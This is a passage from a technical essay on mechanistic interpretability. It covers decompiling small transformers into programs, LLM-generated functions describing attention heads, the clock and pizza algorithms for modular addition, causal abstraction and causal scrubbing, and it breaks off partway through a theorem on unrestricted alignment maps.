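Baroni and colleagues had found in 2025 that trained language models can be fine-tuned to satisfy the assumption with little loss of performance, so it is less arbitrary than it looks. It still fails for some networks.

Where it holds, the rest is mostly a matter of multiplying out brackets. The stream at position $i$ starts as $E\,t_i+P\,p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos` there, and the matrices $E$ and $P$ turn them into the network's own numbers. With query and key matrices $Q$ and $K$, a head in the first layer gives a pair of positions the score

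$$(E\,t_i+P\,p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E\,t_s+P\,p_s)$$

which expands into four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each becomes a `select` line. The matrix in the token-with-token line is $E^\top Q^\top K E$, which has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A person can therefore look up which tokens read from which, whereas the dimensions of the stream usually have no meaning on their own.

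A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines: four `select`, two `aggregate`, one `element_wise_op`, five `project`, and a final line that adds up the scores. Huang and colleagues prove that every network that satisfies the assumption has such a program, and that the program computes the same outputs. They also prove that the residual stream at each layer is a linear combination of the program's variables, so the program matches the network internally too.

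The program needs a separate variable for every route that information can take through the heads. When the task is to find the most frequent letter in a string, a network with one layer and four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, but one with four layers and four heads becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. The long program is exact and executable, but nobody would learn more from reading it than from reading the weights.

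### Finding a short program inside the long one

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by ablation. They give each connection a gate, and closing the gate replaces what passes through it with the same constant for every input. They then train the gates and constants together, using a loss that penalises open gates and changes to the network's output probabilities. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole heads and blocks, then individual routes, and finally single `select` terms. The same process also learns the constants that stand in for the standard deviations.

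They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a small library, such as "the same token", "the position just before" or "keep only the largest entry". They measure success by match accuracy, the proportion of inputs on which the program and the original network make the same prediction at every position that counts. They choose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%.

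The program below comes from a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained to copy a list of distinct numbers. The input has a start marker before the list and a separator after it, and the network must end its copy with an end marker. The listing keeps the original seven lines but gives the variables descriptive names and puts the rules in words.

```
1. one_back = select(query: pos, key: pos, rule: key is just before query)
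2. previous = aggregate(token, scores: one_back)
3. match = select(query: token, key: previous, rule: same token,
                  rule for markers: key is the start marker)
4. fetched = aggregate(token, scores: match)
5. copy = project(fetched, rule: same token, rule for markers: ignore)
6. stop = project(constant that slightly favours the end marker)
7. prediction = to_probabilities(copy + stop)
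```

Suppose the list is 1, 3, 4, 2. Lines 1 and 2 make each position read from the one before it, so `previous` holds the preceding token: the start marker at the 1, then 1 at the 3, 3 at the 4, 4 at the 2, and 2 at the separator. Line 3 compares the latest token with these stored tokens, and line 4 fetches the token at the matching position.

| Latest token | Line 3 selects tokens preceded by | `fetched` | Output |
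|---|---|---|---|
| separator | the start marker | half 1, half start marker | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | separator | end marker |

In the first row, the start marker also qualifies, because it has no predecessor and reads from itself. This does no harm, since line 5 ignores markers. In the last row, `fetched` contains only a marker, so line 5 favours no output and the small constant preference in line 6 determines the result.

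This program reproduced the network's complete output on 94% of the test lists. The mechanism in lines 1 to 4 is an induction head, which other researchers had already found in language models and proposed for this task. The decompilation procedure recovered it automatically. The program was not made for lists with repeats, and given 1, 3, 1, 2, it would reach a tie after copying the first 1, because both 3 and 2 come after a 1. Huang and colleagues compared the program with the network only on lists without repeats, so they did not test this prediction.

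### Which tasks gave short programs

The experiment covered 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as "brackets nested at most four deep". For these, the network had to indicate at each step which symbols could come next. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 150. For each task they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs. The table shows the results for these networks.

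| | Short program found | No short program found |
|---|---|---|
| Works on longer inputs | Most frequent letter, majority of bits, three interleaved majorities, sorting, counting, copying without repeats, copying backwards, copying without repeated pairs; 9 languages | 5 languages |
| Fails on longer inputs | None | Copying with repeats, parity, binary addition; 3 languages |

Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often contain short programs. The evidence for this is good, because the programs come from the networks' own weights and match their outputs on inputs three times as long as any in training. Where the method finds no short program, they infer that the network probably relies on more tangled mechanisms. This is harder to establish, because the method may miss a short program that exists.

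For the bracket languages, the method succeeded at nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12. At depth 3 it failed because it could not make the layer normalisation linear, even though that network was right on every test string. Depth 3 seems unlikely to be inherently harder to explain than depth 12. The method also succeeded for strings with an even number of a's and failed for strings whose length is a multiple of four.

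Repeating the training from different random starting weights also weakened the link between generalising and yielding a short program. All ten networks trained to copy lists without repeated pairs generalised, but only seven could be decompiled. None of the ten trained on interleaved majorities generalised, yet two gave short programs. Huang and colleagues also took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs up to length 50 but poor on longer ones, and required the programs to match them only on the short inputs. This produced programs for three of the networks. The other three did the task well on short inputs by some means that the method could not express briefly.

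The repeated runs gave some evidence that the programs describe algorithms and not just wiring. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program, which averages `token` over the input and outputs the letter with the largest share. The four-layer network with its 16 million lines gave an equivalent three-line program. Conversely, one network that copied lists without repeated pairs changed its algorithm during training, though its performance did not change much. At an early checkpoint, it compared the latest two tokens with earlier pairs by adding two separate `select` scores. By the end of training, a block of neurons combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable, and the network compared these variables instead.

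### What remains unexplained in the short programs

The copying program is unusually readable because library entries cover nearly all of it. Across all the published programs, library entries replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the operations that come from blocks of neurons. The remaining operations still contain learned matrices or functions, which Huang and colleagues display as heat maps or explain by examining sample inputs.

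For brackets nested up to four deep, the program has only four lines. Line 1 averages `token` over the string, giving the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Line 2 applies an `element_wise_op` to these shares, and the last two lines pass the result to the output. So nearly all the work happens in a learned function that line 2 doesn't describe. By examining its inputs and outputs, Huang and colleagues inferred that it allows another opening bracket when

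$$\#\text{open}-\#\text{close}<4\cdot\#\text{start}$$

This limit is correct because there is exactly one start marker. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Since 0.6 − 0.2 is less than 4 × 0.2, another bracket may open. After four opening brackets, the shares are 0.8, 0 and 0.2, and no more may open because 0.8 − 0 equals 4 × 0.2. The rule avoids the flaw of the network that closes Python lists but fails on long ones. Each token's share shrinks as the string grows, including the start marker's, so the comparison still works.

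The inequality is an excellent explanation, but Huang and colleagues ran the learned function in their program and used the inequality only to describe it afterward. In many programs, they also replaced the network's own function. They split blocks with several inputs into blocks with one input each and trained the new blocks to reproduce the original outputs, so these short programs contain small distilled copies of the original blocks.

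The programs also predict the networks' errors poorly. The sorting network was right on 97.8% of lists up to length 50 and on all the longer ones, but its program sorted only 90% of lists correctly and agreed with the network on 90%, so the network does not share most of the program's errors. One wrong number makes a whole list count as wrong, so if errors were spread evenly, 90% agreement on lists of 75 numbers would mean about 99.9% agreement per number. But the network fails on fewer than one list in a hundred, and the match would have to be much closer for us to identify those lists from the program. Making a program more readable sometimes made the match worse. For one network trained on interleaved majorities, using library entries reduced the match from 92% to 80%, below the 90% that counted as success.

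All of these networks are small, and each performs one task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program because its training data are so varied, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

### Python functions for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues worked on language models directly, but tried to describe much less of them. For each attention head, they recorded how much each token attended to every other token in simple children's stories from the TinyStories dataset. They gave a language model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest connections and asked it for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the head's attention pattern. They then showed the language model its best and worst results and let it revise the function once. It produced fewer than 4,000 candidates in total,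 for about $150, and Hayes and colleagues kept one for each of the 1,664 heads in four models.

They scored each function by its overlap with the head, called intersection over union (IoU). If $A_{is}$ is the share that token $i$ really reads from token $s$, and $B_{is}$ is the share according to the function, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,s}\min(A_{is},B_{is})}{\sum_{i,s}\max(A_{is},B_{is})}$$

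If a token attends to three tokens with shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the function assigns all the attention to the first, the score for that row is 0.7 / 1.3, or 0.54. The score is lower than the proportion of attention the function places correctly. Because the shares in each row add up to one, a function that places a proportion $m$ of the attention correctly scores $m/(2-m)$, so a score of 0.69 means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place.

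Hayes and colleagues tested each head with the function written for it and with those written for other heads. The averages they report for the best function are lower in an appendix than in their main text.

| Model | Heads | Function written for the head | Best function, main text | Best function, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
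| Llama-3B | 672 | not tested | 0.79 | not given |

The fourth model, BERT, fitted worst. Its heads can read from later tokens as well as earlier ones, and Hayes and colleagues think this makes their patterns more complex.

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best function was one written for a different head. In TinyLlama this was true of all but one of the 704 heads (99.9%), about what we would expect if the best functions were assigned at random. This suggests that the language model produced a stock of general patterns, such as "read from the first token", rather than descriptions of what was distinctive about each head's examples, and that the search then found which pattern suited which head. That doesn't make the functions false, since a hypothesis can come from anywhere as long as it fits new text. In Llama-3B a few recurring functions fit most of the heads, though Hayes and colleagues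 observe substantial differences between heads that share a pattern.

### Replacing a head with code

A high overlap doesn't show that the function captures what matters about a head, because the missing 20% of the attention might be the important part. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the attention patterns of some heads with the functions' output, let the rest of the model run as usual, and measured the change in perplexity. They started with the heads that had the highest overlap. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. With 25% of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

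This result is hard to interpret without knowing what would happen if the functions were wrong or the heads were missing. In one control, each replaced head received a function from a different category, such as one about syntax instead of one about the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced. All three models failed Hayes and colleagues' check that the categories were cleanly separated, but overlap should have made the wrong functions less harmful. The models clearly depend on where these heads read from. However, a wrong function can do more harm than losing information, because it makes the head copy something irrelevant into the residual stream, so outperforming it is an easy test to pass.

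Setting a head's contribution to zero is a more demanding comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, zeroing the heads did more damage than replacing them with functions at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had no visibly different effect until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token and contribute little. Such heads are easy to describe, so they have high overlap and are replaced first. The limited damage from replacing the first quarter of TinyLlama's heads is therefore no evidence that the functions explain anything that contributes to the model's performance.

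Even the advantage in GPT-2 and Llama-3B may have little to do with the details of the functions. A head that always reads from the first token adds nearly the same numbers to the stream each time, and later layers may rely on them. Zeroing the head removes this constant contribution, but any function that points at the first token preserves it. Two useful further controls would be to freeze each head at its average output, as Gao and colleagues did outside their circuits, and to make every replaced head read from the first token. If the tailored functions did better than both, we could be more confident that their details matter.

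Hayes and colleagues also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found no significant loss with up to 30 or 40% of the heads replaced. Their conclusion that the functions can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads seems too strong. Deleting the heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each set had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, enough to hide a small loss.

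### What the Python functions describe

Even a function that fits perfectly would describe only part of a head. The head's contribution at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{i,j}\,V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $V$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies from it. The function supplies $A$, but the model still supplies $V$ and $x_j$. In the network that closes Python strings, for example, a function could correctly point to the opening quotation mark without containing anything about whether the mark is single or double. That information would still come from the original weights.

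The functions also start from the text, whereas a real head works on the results of earlier layers. The string-closing head finds the opening mark because an earlier neuron is active there. If we ablated that neuron, the head would lose its signal, but a Python function that searches the text for a quotation mark would still point to the right place. The head and the function can agree on every ordinary sentence and still differ when someone changes an internal value, so experiments that change such values are a stricter test of whether the steps are the same. The D-RASP programs are better suited to such tests because their later lines take the results of earlier lines as input.

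Hayes and colleagues also allowed the functions to call spaCy, a software library whose parser, itself a trained neural network, identifies the grammatical relations between words. A function that uses this parser to find each subject's verb may predict a head's attention well, and readers can learn from it which relation the head follows. But the code doesn't explain how the head identifies the verb, because it leaves that step to the parser's weights.

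## Matching the network's internal steps as well as its outputs

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed point, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so ten plus three is one. Small transformers can learn to do this without error. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others reverse-engineered one such network and found that it adds angles, much as a clock hand does. Zhong, Liu and colleagues then trained similar networks and found that some get the same answers by another method, which nobody could have discovered from the answers alone (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023).

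### Clock and pizza

The networks added numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. Both methods begin by placing each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Here $w=2\pi k/59$, and $k$ is a whole number that emerges in training. The clock method multiplies the coordinates of the two input points to get the point for their sum:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

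It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

The pizza method doesn't multiply the inputs. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour face with 30° between numbers, 5 + 8 and 10 + 3 both come to 1. The midpoint of 5 and 8 lies at 195°, and the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 15°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The network therefore only has to work out which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. It can double the angle using absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. (The two are equal at 0°, 45° and 90°, and at 15° they are 0.71 and 0.87.)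 The resulting score is approximately

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is a weakness when the two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite on the circle. On the 12-hour face, 4 and 10 are opposite each other, and so are 1 and 7. Both pairs have the centre as their midpoint, even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but when two are nearly opposite, the score is close to zero for every candidate. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is not nearly opposite on another.

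Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention they fixed at a constant. Attention can multiply one input by another, which the clock method requires, while ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values. They measured how the scores respond to tiny changes in the two input points. The pizza method uses only the sum of the points, so the same change to either one should have the same effect. The similarity of the two effects averaged 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the other. They also looked at the score of the correct answer, which should depend on $a-b$ in the pizza method but not in the clock method. They found a strong dependence only in the network with constant attention.

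Finally, they removed all but one circle. The accuracy of the network with constant attention fell to 33% overall, and to zero for particular values of $a-b$, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the remaining scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

A formula for the wrong algorithm scored 75% here, which is a reason to be cautious about explanations that fit moderately well. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. The formula's score falls within that range, although the two measures aren't quite the same.

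There are also more than two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. In both, the neurons form clusters, each with its own frequency. In one pizza network, the cluster with frequency 15 responds most strongly to numbers about 59/15, or 3.93, apart, so a neuron strongly active for one number is also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and below it. Each cluster narrows the answer down to an evenly spaced set of candidates, and together the clusters single out one. This resembles the Chinese remainder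 theorem, which implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number below 15. I don't think the two papers conflict, because whether clock and pizza are the same algorithm depends on which operations count as basic. They are the same if narrowing the answer down to evenly spaced candidates is a basic operation, but different if the basic operations are multiplication and absolute value.

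### Causal abstraction

Zhong and colleagues designed their tests for these two methods. Causal abstraction is a general way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes the low-level causal facts that a network's weights already supply.

Their definition treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism that computes each variable's value from other variables. In a network, the variables are the inputs and the activations. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms with constants, for example by holding a neuron at 5 regardless of its inputs. Choosing an input is also an intervention, on the input variables.

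Suppose $\mathcal L$ is the network, $\mathcal H$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. We need a map $\tau$ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ that translates interventions. The algorithm abstracts the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The results have to agree for all the algorithm's variables, including the intermediate ones.

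In a constructive abstraction, the maps have a simple form. Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, no neuron belongs to two groups, and a separate function for each group converts its activations into a value of the variable. The algorithm leaves out any neurons that belong to no group. The groups and their functions form the alignment map, which matches the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps. A weights file does not contain this map.

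Researchers usually test the condition with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activations of one group of neurons with those from another input, the source. They make the matching replacement in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of replacements for which the outputs agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, it is the proportion of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Taking activations from a source input has an advantage over setting neurons to arbitrary numbers, because each group only receives activations that it has on some real input.

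### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a tiny network built by hand. It receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, and determines whether two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. For (1, 0, 1, 0) the answer is yes, because both pairs are unequal. For (0, 0, 1, 0) it is no. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

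```
B1 = (x1 equals x2)
B2 = (x3 equals x4)
answer = (B1 equals B2)
```

The network's first layer has four neurons. Each computes a difference and replaces negative results with zero, so the layer's activations are

$$\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad \max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad \max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad \max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

The first two add up to $d_1=|x_1-x_2|$ and the last two to $d_2=|x_3-x_4|$. The second layer computes $\max(0,d_1-d_2)$, $\max(0,d_2-d_1)$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The output neuron combines these with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

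$$y=\max\big(0,\ |d_1-d_2|-0.99\,d_1-0.99\,d_2\big)$$

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no. Some copies of the paper show the last two weights without their minus signs, but the network works only if they are negative. With +0.99, the output for (1, 0, 1, 0) would be 1.98, which means no. The longer version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* also subtracts these terms.

The alignment map assigns B1 to the first two neurons of the first layer and B2 to the other two. Each variable is true if its two neurons have equal activations, which happens only when both are 0. The map assigns no variable to the second layer.

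| Input | First layer | Second layer | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), with B1's neurons taken from (1, 1, 0, 0) | **0, 0**, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |

The last row is an interchange intervention. The base and the source both give yes when run normally, but the mixture gives no. The algorithm predicts this, because taking B1 from (1, 1, 0, 0) makes it true, while B2 is still false because 1 and 0 differ, so the answer is no. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 such replacements for B1, another 256 for B2, and 4,096 that replace both from separate sources. The network and the algorithm give the same answer on all of them, because the second layer depends only on $d_1$ and $d_2$, each of which is 0 when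 its pair is equal and 1 when it isn't.

Suppose someone proposes a different algorithm, which compares the first number with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results are the same. For zeros and ones this gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, because both algorithms output yes exactly when the number of ones is even. But if we assign the result of the first comparison to the neurons that belonged to B1, the network and the algorithm agree on exactly half of the 256 replacements, which is no better than guessing. No other choice of neurons would work either, because the neurons after the input don't retain the information this algorithm needs. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) produce the same activations in all of those neurons, yet the first number equals the third only in (0, 0, 0, 0).

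Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a similar task with shapes, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched B1 and B2. They found a match after rotating the space of a layer's activations, so that each variable corresponded to directions in that space rather than to particular neurons. An interchange intervention then rotates the activations, replaces some of the new coordinates, and rotates them back. It matters which transformations are allowed, because if any reversible one is acceptable, almost every network that does a task matches every algorithm for it.

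An algorithm can also match the network well without anybody understanding it. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) shrinks trained networks by replacing some neurons with constants or with weighted sums of the remaining neurons, and treats the smaller network as the algorithm. The alignment map is fixed in advance, since each remaining neuron corresponds to itself. Asiaee proves that if the original network's highest score always leads the next by at least $\gamma$, and the smaller network's scores have an expected squared error of $D$ under the interventions, then the interchange intervention accuracy is at least $1-4D/\gamma^2$. With a lead of 1 and an error of 0.01, the accuracy is at least 96%. But the smaller network would still need explaining, as a distilled copy would.

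### Why an explanation must state its domain

The network that compares pairs matches its algorithm perfectly when the inputs are zeros and ones. If the inputs can be any real numbers, it doesn't. Call the larger of the two differences $l$ and the smaller one $s$. The output is then

$$y=\max\big(0,\ (l-s)-0.99(l+s)\big)=\max(0,\ 0.01\,l-1.99\,s)$$

This is above zero whenever $s$ is less than $l/199$. For the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), both pairs are unequal, so the algorithm's answer is yes. But the differences are 1 and 0.001, so the network's output is 0.01 − 0.00199 = 0.00801, which means no. When one difference is less than 1/199 of the other, the network treats the pair with the smaller difference as equal.

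Changing −0.99 to −0.999 would reduce the fraction to 1/1999 but not remove the problem. Changing it to −1 would make the output 0 for every input. No weights would work for all real numbers, because the network's output changes gradually as its inputs change, whereas the output of an equality test must change abruptly as soon as two equal numbers become different.

"The network checks whether each pair is equal and compares the results" is therefore true for zeros and ones but false for real numbers. Unless the domain is stated, readers can't tell which claim is meant. Interchange interventions on zeros and ones could not have revealed the difference, because they use only activations that those inputs produce. The full example in *Causal Abstraction* has the same restriction. It encodes three shapes as fixed pairs of numbers, and the alignment map is undefined for anything else.

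We can repair the explanation by changing its variables. Suppose the algorithm computes the two differences instead of two true-or-false values, and answers no if one difference is more than 199 times the other. This algorithm matches the network for all real inputs, with or without interventions. It is less intuitive, but it predicts the network's mistakes.

Geiger and colleagues consider a similar choice. A network that carries out a simple algorithm except on one input is, strictly speaking, implementing a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. They suggest that the simple one may still explain more, partly because generally looking for simple algorithms may lead to better predictions. That is plausible when the exception is an isolated accident. Here the exceptions follow a rule, so the version that contains the 199 is more useful to someone who needs to know when the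 network fails.

We usually can't list every input that matters, and Geiger and colleagues note that we often want to predict what a system will do in situations we haven't observed. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces might be using the three-step algorithm. If so, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If they fail, we would conclude that they recognise sameness only within a narrower domain. Researchers likewise need to test an alignment map on inputs they didn't use to fit it.

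### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a related test. An interchange intervention often changes the network's output, and we check whether it changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve the network's behaviour if the explanation is right, and makes as many of them as possible at once.

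A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's own computation, a simpler graph called the interpretation, and a correspondence that links each node of the interpretation to one node of the network. Researchers may rearrange the network's graph as long as it gives the same results on the dataset. The correspondence implies that two inputs are interchangeable at a node if the interpretation has the same value there for both, and that any part of the network without a counterpart in the interpretation doesn't matter. It doesn't specify how to convert activations into values.

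Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. Part C also feeds into D but is irrelevant. One round of scrubbing could go like this:

1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes.
2. For D, draw an input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
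3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9). Give A the 4, and take its other two numbers from a random input.
4. For B, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number is greater than 3, such as (2, 3, 5). Give B the 3, and again take its other numbers from a random input.
5. Run C on a random input.
6. Run D on the results, and compare its output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

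None of the original three numbers is left, but if the hypothesis is correct the output should still be yes.

Redwood Research prefers this resampling to setting irrelevant parts to zero or to their average. Under the hypothesis, C's activations carry no relevant information about the current input, but they may still be used. An average can also be a number that the network never produces, which resampling avoids by taking the activation from another input. For example, in the circuit that closes Python strings, one neuron distinguishes double from single quotation marks by its sign, and its average could be close to zero, which corresponds to neither.

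After many rounds, we can compare the scrubbed network's average loss, meaning its average penalty for wrong or uncertain outputs, with the original network's. Redwood Research expresses the result as

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the original network's loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned to different inputs. A perfect hypothesis recovers 100%, and one that leaves no connection between input and output recovers about 0%.

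They tried this on a small transformer that determines whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. They claimed that the model relies mainly on three attention heads. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. A hypothesis that added an account of where the first two heads get their information recovered 88% of the loss. One that instead added an account of the third head recovered 84%, and one that added both recovered 72%.

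Redwood Research also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer language model. In this account, the head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, as in the copying program that Huang and colleagues decompiled. On web text, this simple version recovered only 35%. It reached 86% after Redwood Research revised it to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, added further routes for information, and treated three earlier heads as special cases. The simple version almost completely explains a network trained only to copy lists, but it is a rather poor explanation of the similar mechanism in a network trained on ordinary text.

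### How a hypothesis can pass while leaving things out

The percentages are hard to interpret. A confident network does very badly on shuffled answers, worse than if it had guessed cautiously, so scoring above 0% is easy. For the bracket network, the hypothesis that recovered 72% left a loss of 1.22, while always giving the same probability of "balanced" would have given a loss of only 0.57. One of the researchers later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs on which the network fails. The researcher also reports that the disappointing scores contributed to Redwood Research's decision to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

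The score also depends on how much a hypothesis claims. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail, which is why the bracket network's score fell as the hypothesis became more detailed. At the other extreme, a hypothesis whose interpretation is a copy of the network recovers 100%, because it permits only replacements that make no difference.

Even a specific hypothesis can be wrong and still pass causal scrubbing, because the test only checks which inputs are interchangeable. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example in which a node computes $1/x$ but is interpreted as computing $x$. Two inputs with the same $x$ also have the same $1/x$, so no replacement can reveal the error. Allowing only linear conversions between activations and values would distinguish the two. Redwood Research acknowledges a similar problem with features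 that always occur together in the dataset. If every sentence about Paris also mentioned France, scrubbing could not distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. If only one text in the dataset has a certain property, there is nothing to replace it with, so the test can't check any claim about that property.

Leaving something out of a hypothesis can also improve its score. Suppose a network's errors come from two parts whose contributions are both +1 or both −1. Their sum is then +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If the hypothesis omits this correlation, scrubbing draws the two contributions from separate inputs, so they sometimes cancel and the variance falls to 2. The scrubbed network may then score better than it would if the hypothesis included the correlation.

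In another case, a network combines a rule of thumb with a mechanism that weakens the rule where it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, this mechanism only does harm, so leaving it out of the hypothesis can lower the loss. Suppose the network's loss is 0.5, omitting the mechanism lowers it by 0.1, and omitting some useful part raises it by 0.1. A hypothesis that omits both has a loss of 0.5, so it recovers 100% of the loss. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to change its score as much as possible. Here the adversary would restore the mechanism, which would raise the loss to 0.6 and reveal that the hypothesis omits something useful.

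## The proof that unrestricted matching is empty, and the replies

Causal abstraction lets the researcher choose the alignment map, and its definition sets no limit on how complicated the map may be. Philosophers had found a similar gap in early accounts of when a physical object carries out a computation. In 2025, computer scientists proved that causal abstraction has the same gap unless we restrict the maps.

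### Whether a rock computes

On the early accounts, an object implements a computation if we can map its physical states to the computation's states so that the two sequences agree. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, that almost any object meets this condition for almost any computation. Searle's best-known example was a wall, which on these accounts runs the word processor WordStar. Suppose a machine has three states and follows the rule that A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. If it starts in A, it goes through A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state at each of four moments. If we map its first and third states to A and its second and fourth to B, the rock goes through the same sequence.

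David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping has to cover what would have happened as well as what did. The machine would have gone to A if it had started in C, but our mapping assigns nothing in the rock to C. This requirement alone is not enough, because a clock with a dial could meet it. We could map the clock's readings with the dial at 1 to a run that starts in A, and its readings with the dial at 2 to a run that starts in C. Chalmers therefore also treated a computation's state as a list of components. He required each component to have its own physical part, and the parts to affect one another as the computation's rules require.

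Geiger and colleagues present causal abstraction as a more exact version of this idea, in which groups of neurons are the parts and interventions test what would have happened. In the hand-built network that compares two pairs of numbers, these demands ruled out a rival algorithm that gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. But that test used only maps that assign groups of neurons to variables. Researchers who study trained networks usually transform the activations first, and the transformation can do much more than reveal structure already in them.

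### The theorem and its proof

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider maps that may apply any reversible function to a layer's activations before assigning the new coordinates to variables. They make five assumptions:

1. We can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
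3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it, without a tie for the highest score.
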